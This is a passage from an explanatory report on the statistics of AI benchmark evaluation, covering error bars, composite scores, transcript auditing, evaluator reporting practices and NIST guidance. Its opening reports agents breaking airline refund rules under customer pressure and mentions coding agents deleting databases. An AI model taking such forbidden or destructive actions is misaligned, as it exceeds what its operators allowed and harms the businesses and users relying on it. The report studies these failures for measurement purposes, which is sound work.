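Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction for safety. If the question is whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed incidents settle it, and the analyst should mainly try not to miss any. To estimate how a behavior relates to success, the analyst also has to limit false alarms. In their own study, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash on 13 airline tasks where the customer pushes for a forbidden refund or upgrade. The transcripts can prove that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes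 breaks the rules under pressure, but the factor of four is based on only 13 tasks and could be quite different on another set.

Rankings need even more evidence because they depend on the difference between two rates. Liu's corrections reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among the leaderboard's archived airline runs. But each run covered only about 41 tasks, and Liu does not treat the remaining small gaps between scaffolds as established.

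### Objections and safeguards

If analysts choose striking cases to study, they cannot use them to estimate a proportion, however many they collect. Dong and colleagues instead sampled runs at random within fixed quotas for each benchmark, so their 15.3% is an estimate for recorded failures in that mix of benchmarks.

Raters also disagree. Dong and colleagues had two language models and two groups of people independently judge the same 104 runs. The share of verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the rater. The sample deliberately included every run on which the language models had disagreed, so ordinary runs should produce less disagreement, but the choice of rater could still matter about as much as the choice of runs. The two language models also agreed much more on whether a verdict was right than on why an agent had failed. Their *kappa*, a measure of agreement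 that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.71 for verdicts and 0.41 for causes. Claims about causes therefore need more checking than claims about scoring errors.

Transcripts are not always accurate either. Liu found that 68% of 2,334 archived airline records listed the grader's actions as the agent's. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct solution.

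A more serious problem is that an analyst can nearly always find some explanation after seeing the results. Suppose a system passes four tasks out of eight, and the analyst considers 20 unrelated features, each present in four of the tasks. Any one feature has a 2 in 70 chance of perfectly separating the passes from the failures, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 44%. With 80 tasks, a perfect match by luck would be practically impossible.

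The remedy is to settle the categories first and then apply them to tasks that weren't used to form them. Dong and colleagues used eight runs to refine their categories and left those runs out of the results. Mohl and colleagues stopped adjusting their *scanners*, language models instructed to look for particular flaws, before testing them on new tasks. But the people who checked the scanners' work could see the scanners' output. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding such output from raters, and using several raters when the category is a matter of judgment.

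Another objection is that an evaluator could spend the same money on a larger test. Kirgis and colleagues reply that evaluators learn more from reading a small set of logs than from additional runs. This is plausible for repeated runs of the same tasks, which soon stop improving the score's precision. It is less convincing for new tasks, which provide information about the task population that reading logs cannot.

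### A broad battery with a deep subset

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by running many tasks with automatic scoring and studying a random subset closely. The subset then corrects the score for the whole battery:

corrected score = average automatic score on all tasks + average of (careful score − automatic score) in the subset.

The battery of 80 tasks with 10 items each has a standard error of 2.8 points. If analysts rescore 12 randomly chosen tasks and their corrections have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average correction is 10/√12 × √(1 − 12/80), or 2.7 points. If the careful scores vary between tasks as much as the automatic ones, the corrected score has a standard error of 3.9 points and an interval of about ±8. Using only the 12 closely studied tasks would give about ±16. The correction improves accuracy on average only if the automatic scorer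 is off by more than 2.7 points overall, because a smaller bias adds less error than the correction's noise.

A random subset of tasks can miss rare flaws. If eight of the 80 tasks are broken, 12 random tasks will include none of them 26% of the time. Mohl and colleagues calculate that people must read about 75 transcripts without finding a flaw to rule out a flaw rate of 5%, assuming that readers catch 80% of flaws. At that rate, the chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. This calculation assumes that transcripts are independent. For flaws built into a task, such as an answer left in a file, the evaluator needs about 75 tasks, because ten transcripts of one task mostly repeat the same evidence. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed battery of eight tasks can inspect all eight instead of sampling.

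Scanners can direct reviewers to where flaws are more likely. Mohl and colleagues scanned 1,081 transcripts for leaked answers and had people check 333 of them, deliberately oversampling the flagged ones. They then weighted each checked transcript by the number it represented. Suppose a scanner flags 20 of 80 tasks, and analysts check ten flagged and ten unflagged tasks, finding six flaws among the flagged tasks and one among the unflagged. Each checked flagged task represents two tasks and each checked unflagged task represents six, so the estimate is 6 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 18 flawed tasks, or 23%. Without the weights it would be 35%. The estimate is still rough because a third of it comes from the single flaw found among the unflagged tasks.

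Evaluators should study the unflagged tasks too, because scanners miss many problems. In the search for leaked answers, the scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the cases that people confirmed, and the one based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%. Evaluators should also study the same subset of tasks for every system they compare, because a correction measured on one system can be badly wrong for another. Liu's regrading raised the general scaffold's score by 13 points and barely changed the other's.

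## How composite scores are reported and what an honest report contains

The methods in the earlier sections help readers only if evaluators use them and say which one they used. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 71 (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That count includes any such method, whether or not it was suitable.

The review ends in 2024 and leaves out most company announcements and leaderboards, where many people see benchmark scores. Papers from 2026 still rely on its figure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites the figure but cautions that it does not mean every reported difference is noise. Without an uncertainty analysis, however, readers cannot tell which differences are.

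Software explains part of the gap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that commercial evaluation tools such as Weave and promptfoo did not calculate uncertainty at the time of writing. LLM Comparator displayed 95% intervals, but with no description of how they were computed.

Papers that report a spread may still leave out an important source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark whose model comparisons include standard deviations over multiple runs. Those standard deviations measure only how much scores vary when models answer the same questions again.

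### What published error bars measure

Vals AI, a company that runs its own benchmarks in fields such as finance and coding, defines its error bars more clearly than most evaluators do. All of its error bars show standard errors, but how it calculates them depends on the benchmark.

For a benchmark that a model takes once, Vals AI uses the ordinary standard error over items, following Miller. This standard error already reflects the randomness of the model's answers, contrary to what Vals AI says, because the spread between item results includes that randomness.

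For benchmarks with several runs, such as the mathematics competition AIME, Vals AI averages each run and computes the standard error over those averages. This measures how much scores vary between runs on the same questions. Suppose a test has 30 questions, and a model always passes 21 of them, always fails 3 and passes the other 6 half of the time. Its average is 80%. The standard error is about 7 percentage points if computed over the questions in a single run, but about 1.4 points if computed over the averages of eight runs. Two error bars on the same website can therefore differ fivefold in length because one measures variation between questions and the other measures variation between runs.

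For a composite of several tasks, Vals AI pools the standard errors of the components:

SE = √( Σ wₖ² × SEₖ² ) / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of task k and SEₖ is its standard error. The formula has no term for differences between tasks, so the result suits only the fixed-battery target. If a component's standard error comes from repeated runs, the pooled figure leaves out the choice of that component's items as well.

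Other evaluators explain their error bars less fully. Arawjo's blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* surveys some of their charts. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, prints its averages with an unexplained plus-or-minus figure, which its full leaderboard calls only a "range". The research group Epoch AI identifies its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. Anthropic describes some recent bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", but doesn't give a confidence level or make clear whether the bars are intervals. Anthropic's bars suit only the fixed-battery target, at any confidence level.

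METR was the only evaluator Arawjo found that drew and labeled 95% confidence intervals. Its error bars are also the only ones in this group known to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because its bootstrap resamples task families and tasks as well as attempts.

### How readers misread the bars

The length of an unlabeled bar can mean almost anything. In the first section's example, system A led system B by an average of 7.5 points on eight tasks of 100 items each. Suppose A's average is 63.75%, with the task scores given in the model report below. An evaluator could draw any of these bars around it:

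| What the bar shows | Length on each side |
|---|---|
| Standard error, fixed battery (Vals AI's pooled formula) | 1.6 points |
| 95% interval, fixed battery | 3.1 points |
| Standard error, task population | 6.3 points |
| 95% interval, task population | 14.8 points |
| Standard deviation of the eight task scores | 17.7 points |

The longest bar is nearly eleven times as long as the shortest. It shows the standard deviation, which describes how much A's results differ from task to task, not how uncertain their average is.

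The most common confusion is between a standard error and a 95% interval. The range within one standard error of the score contains the true value about 68% of the time in a large sample, and about 65% of the time with eight tasks. Arawjo argues that viewers treat standard-error bars as almost certain to contain the true value, and advises them to roughly double the bars' width mentally. With eight tasks, they would need to multiply it by 2.4 to get a 95% interval.

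Viewers also look for gaps between error bars to judge whether scores differ. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their bars of one standard error just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either score, so the difference is only 1.4 of its own standard errors and the p-value is about 0.16. A gap between such bars can therefore be weak evidence of a difference. If the 95% intervals just touch instead, the p-value is about 0.006, so the difference can be significant even when those intervals overlap slightly.

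With the pooled standard errors, A's error bar runs from 62.1% to 65.4% and B's from 54.5% to 58.0%. The interval for A's lead on new tasks includes zero, even though these bars look well separated.

Arawjo also proposes replacing the bars with a band that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits. This discourages viewers from treating the end of the interval as a sharp cutoff. But a band based on the pooled standard error would still leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

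### Two small benchmarks that state their limits

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 30 tasks in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning experiment by changing its settings five times. A score of 0 means the agent matched the starting result, and 1 means it matched or beat a published one. The composite score is the plain average over the tasks.

Their 95% intervals come from 20,000 bootstrap resamples of whole tasks, drawn separately within seven research categories. For models they could run themselves, they report the variation over three random seeds in a separate table. They ran commercial models only once, and warn that those models' intervals "should not be interpreted as uncertainty across repeated API executions". A single run cannot show how much scores vary between runs, although noise in that run's task scores widens the intervals.

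The paper also reports paired differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.407 (interval 0.264 to 0.541) and GPT-5.5 scored 0.305 (interval 0.174 to 0.433). The two intervals overlap heavily, but the paired interval for the difference, 0.007 to 0.208, just excludes zero.

That result is less secure than it looks, because some of the categories have only two or three tasks, which makes narrowness bias stronger than it would be for 30 tasks drawn together. If scores vary about equally in every category, the bootstrap standard error is about 12% too small, and omitting the t multiplier narrows the interval by another 5%. Correcting both would widen the interval to roughly −0.01 to 0.23, which includes zero.

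Two graph-learning tasks account for almost 40% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead. On one of them, the two agents reached accuracies of 85.2% and 84.4%. Because the starting result and the published one were only 1.6 points apart, scaling turned this 0.8-point gap into scores of 1 and 0.56. A report should explain how it puts different tasks on one scale, since the scaling can give a task extra influence even when all tasks have equal weight.

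Huai and colleagues also show how much a scoring rule matters. On their main score, which uses each agent's final attempt, random search (which picks settings blindly) scored −0.034, below all six open-weight models. When they counted the best of the five attempts instead, random search scored 0.325 and beat all six. Publishing both results lets readers see that random search often found good settings but did not keep them.

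*RideWay*, a benchmark for ride-booking agents, resamples its 14 leaderboard tasks rather than the 42 attempts at them, and prints an interval beside every rank. The paper notes that the intervals of all neighboring ranks overlap. The top model is clearly distinguishable only from models ranked 14th or lower, so the paper advises readers to look for a leading group, a trailing group and a broad middle.

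Paired differences might have separated more of the models, since all 24 were tested on the same tasks. The bottom row also has a zero-width interval, a common fault, because the last model scored zero to three decimal places.

### What official guidance and checklists require

NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks for language models, on January 30, 2026, and accepted public comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, the guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results.

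NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial draft in its own guidance, which builds on the draft but does not cover how to interpret results. The network does tell evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, because the definition limits the claims they can make. In November, NIST opened another draft, SP 2400-801, for comment. The title of NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), indicates that this draft is about uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks.

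Arawjo notes that NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators for confidence intervals, but finds that such guidelines often don't recommend a method. Where specific advice exists, it tends to assume a large benchmark. For system A, an evaluator could report either ±3 points or ±15 and still satisfy a request for a 95% interval that doesn't specify a method.

Under the more exact checklist reprinted in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. If they have not checked that errors follow a bell curve, they should preferably report a bar of two standard errors without calling it a 96% interval. Small batteries are another reason to avoid that label, because with eight tasks,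 two standard errors on either side of the mean cover the true value only about 91% of the time, even if scores follow a bell curve.

In their checklist, Bean and colleagues also recommend that authors report the sample size and justify its *statistical power*, the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. They suggest including the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item.

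### A model report for eight tasks

The following invented report compares systems A and B on a set of programming tasks. Scores are percentages of items passed, and differences are in percentage points.

| Task | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 84 | 54 | +30 |
| Writing tests | 79 | 54 | +25 |
| Reviewing code | 73 | 53 | +20 |
| Writing database queries | 62 | 47 | +15 |
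| Cleaning data | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 66 | 71 | −5 |
| Upgrading libraries | 41 | 51 | −10 |
| Patching security flaws | 34 | 49 | −15 |
| Composite, equal weights | 63.8 | 56.3 | +7.5 |
| 95% interval, same tasks with new items | 61 to 67 | 53 to 60 | +3 to +12 |
| 95% interval, new tasks of this kind | 49 to 79 | 48 to 64 | −7 to +22 |
| Range when one task is left out | 61 to 68 | 54 to 58 | +4 to +11 |

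The notes under the table should list eight tasks, 100 items per task and one run per item, for a total of 800 runs per system. They should state that both systems took the same items and name the model versions, scaffolds and grader. They should also explain how the designers found the eight tasks, since the interval for new tasks depends on it.

The report should explain why the evaluator chose these weights. Here, the evaluator might have had no data on how often programmers do each kind of work and fixed equal weights before seeing any results. The report can then show how another reasonable choice would change the result. If library upgrades and security patches counted double, A's lead would shrink from 7.5 points to 3.5.

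A report should specify whether each interval applies to the same tasks or to new ones, and how it was calculated. The interval for the same tasks extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, using Vals AI's method of pooling the standard errors within tasks. For the lead, this calculation also assumes that the two systems' item results are unrelated apart from the difficulty of each task. The interval for new tasks is a t interval calculated from the eight task scores or, for the lead, from the eight differences in the last column.

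The bottom row shows that A's lead stays between 4 and 11 points whichever task the evaluator leaves out. This range is not a confidence interval, and an entirely new battery could change the lead much more.

The report should also give the smallest difference the battery could reliably detect. When differences vary this much between tasks, Miller's formula gives about 17 points for an 80% chance of detection. Allowing for the small number of tasks raises this to nearly 20 points. A reader who knows this will not take the lack of a significant lead as evidence that the two systems are equally good.

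The results support a sentence such as *On these eight programming tasks, system A's pass rate was 7.5 percentage points higher than system B's (95% interval for new items in the same tasks: 3 to 12).* They do not support the broader claim that system A is better than system B at programming, because that claim needs the interval for new tasks, which includes a lead for B.

### Whether to publish a composite at all

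An evaluator could avoid many of these problems by reporting the eight task scores without an average. The composite doesn't show the most useful finding in the table, that A is strong at fixing bugs and weak at patching security flaws. The composite's interval for new tasks is 30 points wide, and a reader who repeats the headline score will probably leave out the interval.

Existing advice partly supports this view. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed define what they measure as a combination of several abilities, and they recommend measuring each ability separately. They accept that combining measures can be useful when no single measure is adequate. Arawjo's statistics package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

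Applied to tasks, that minimum would rule out a composite for this battery. But Arawjo describes the cutoff as only loosely informed by simulations, and although the package offers no guarantees below it, some intervals there may still be valid. The cutoff also applies to items rather than tasks, so a user who entered all 800 results could pass the check with only eight tasks.

The usual reply is that readers will average the task scores anyway. That prediction is plausible, because averaging eight numbers takes seconds and buyers often have to choose one system. A reader who averages them alone gets 63.8 and 56.3, with no interval and no justification for the weights. The published table would also let each developer advertise the tasks on which its system did best.

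Leaving out the composite does not remove the statistical problem either. Each task score comes from 100 items, so the difference between two systems on one task has a margin of error of about 13 points, and B's leads of 5 and 10 points could easily be noise. If two systems were equally good on all eight tasks, a reader who tested each difference at the 5% level would have about a 34% chance of at least one false finding.

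For a battery like this one, whose tasks share a scale and belong to one kind of work, the reply is the stronger argument. The evaluator should publish the composite below the task scores, with the interval for new tasks beside it. In a longer leaderboard, it is better to group systems that the data cannot separate than to give them numbered ranks.

The case for leaving out a composite score is stronger when the tasks have no common scale, when the weights would be arbitrary, or when there are only three or four tasks. With so few tasks, the interval for new tasks is usually too wide to help anyone choose between systems. A report without a composite score can describe each result and state that it does not rank the systems.

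NIST faces a similar problem in AITE, its new program for testing AI models on data they have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency has cautioned against overinterpreting early results because the first version has relatively few datasets and tasks. An interval for scores on new tasks would show readers how uncertain those results are.
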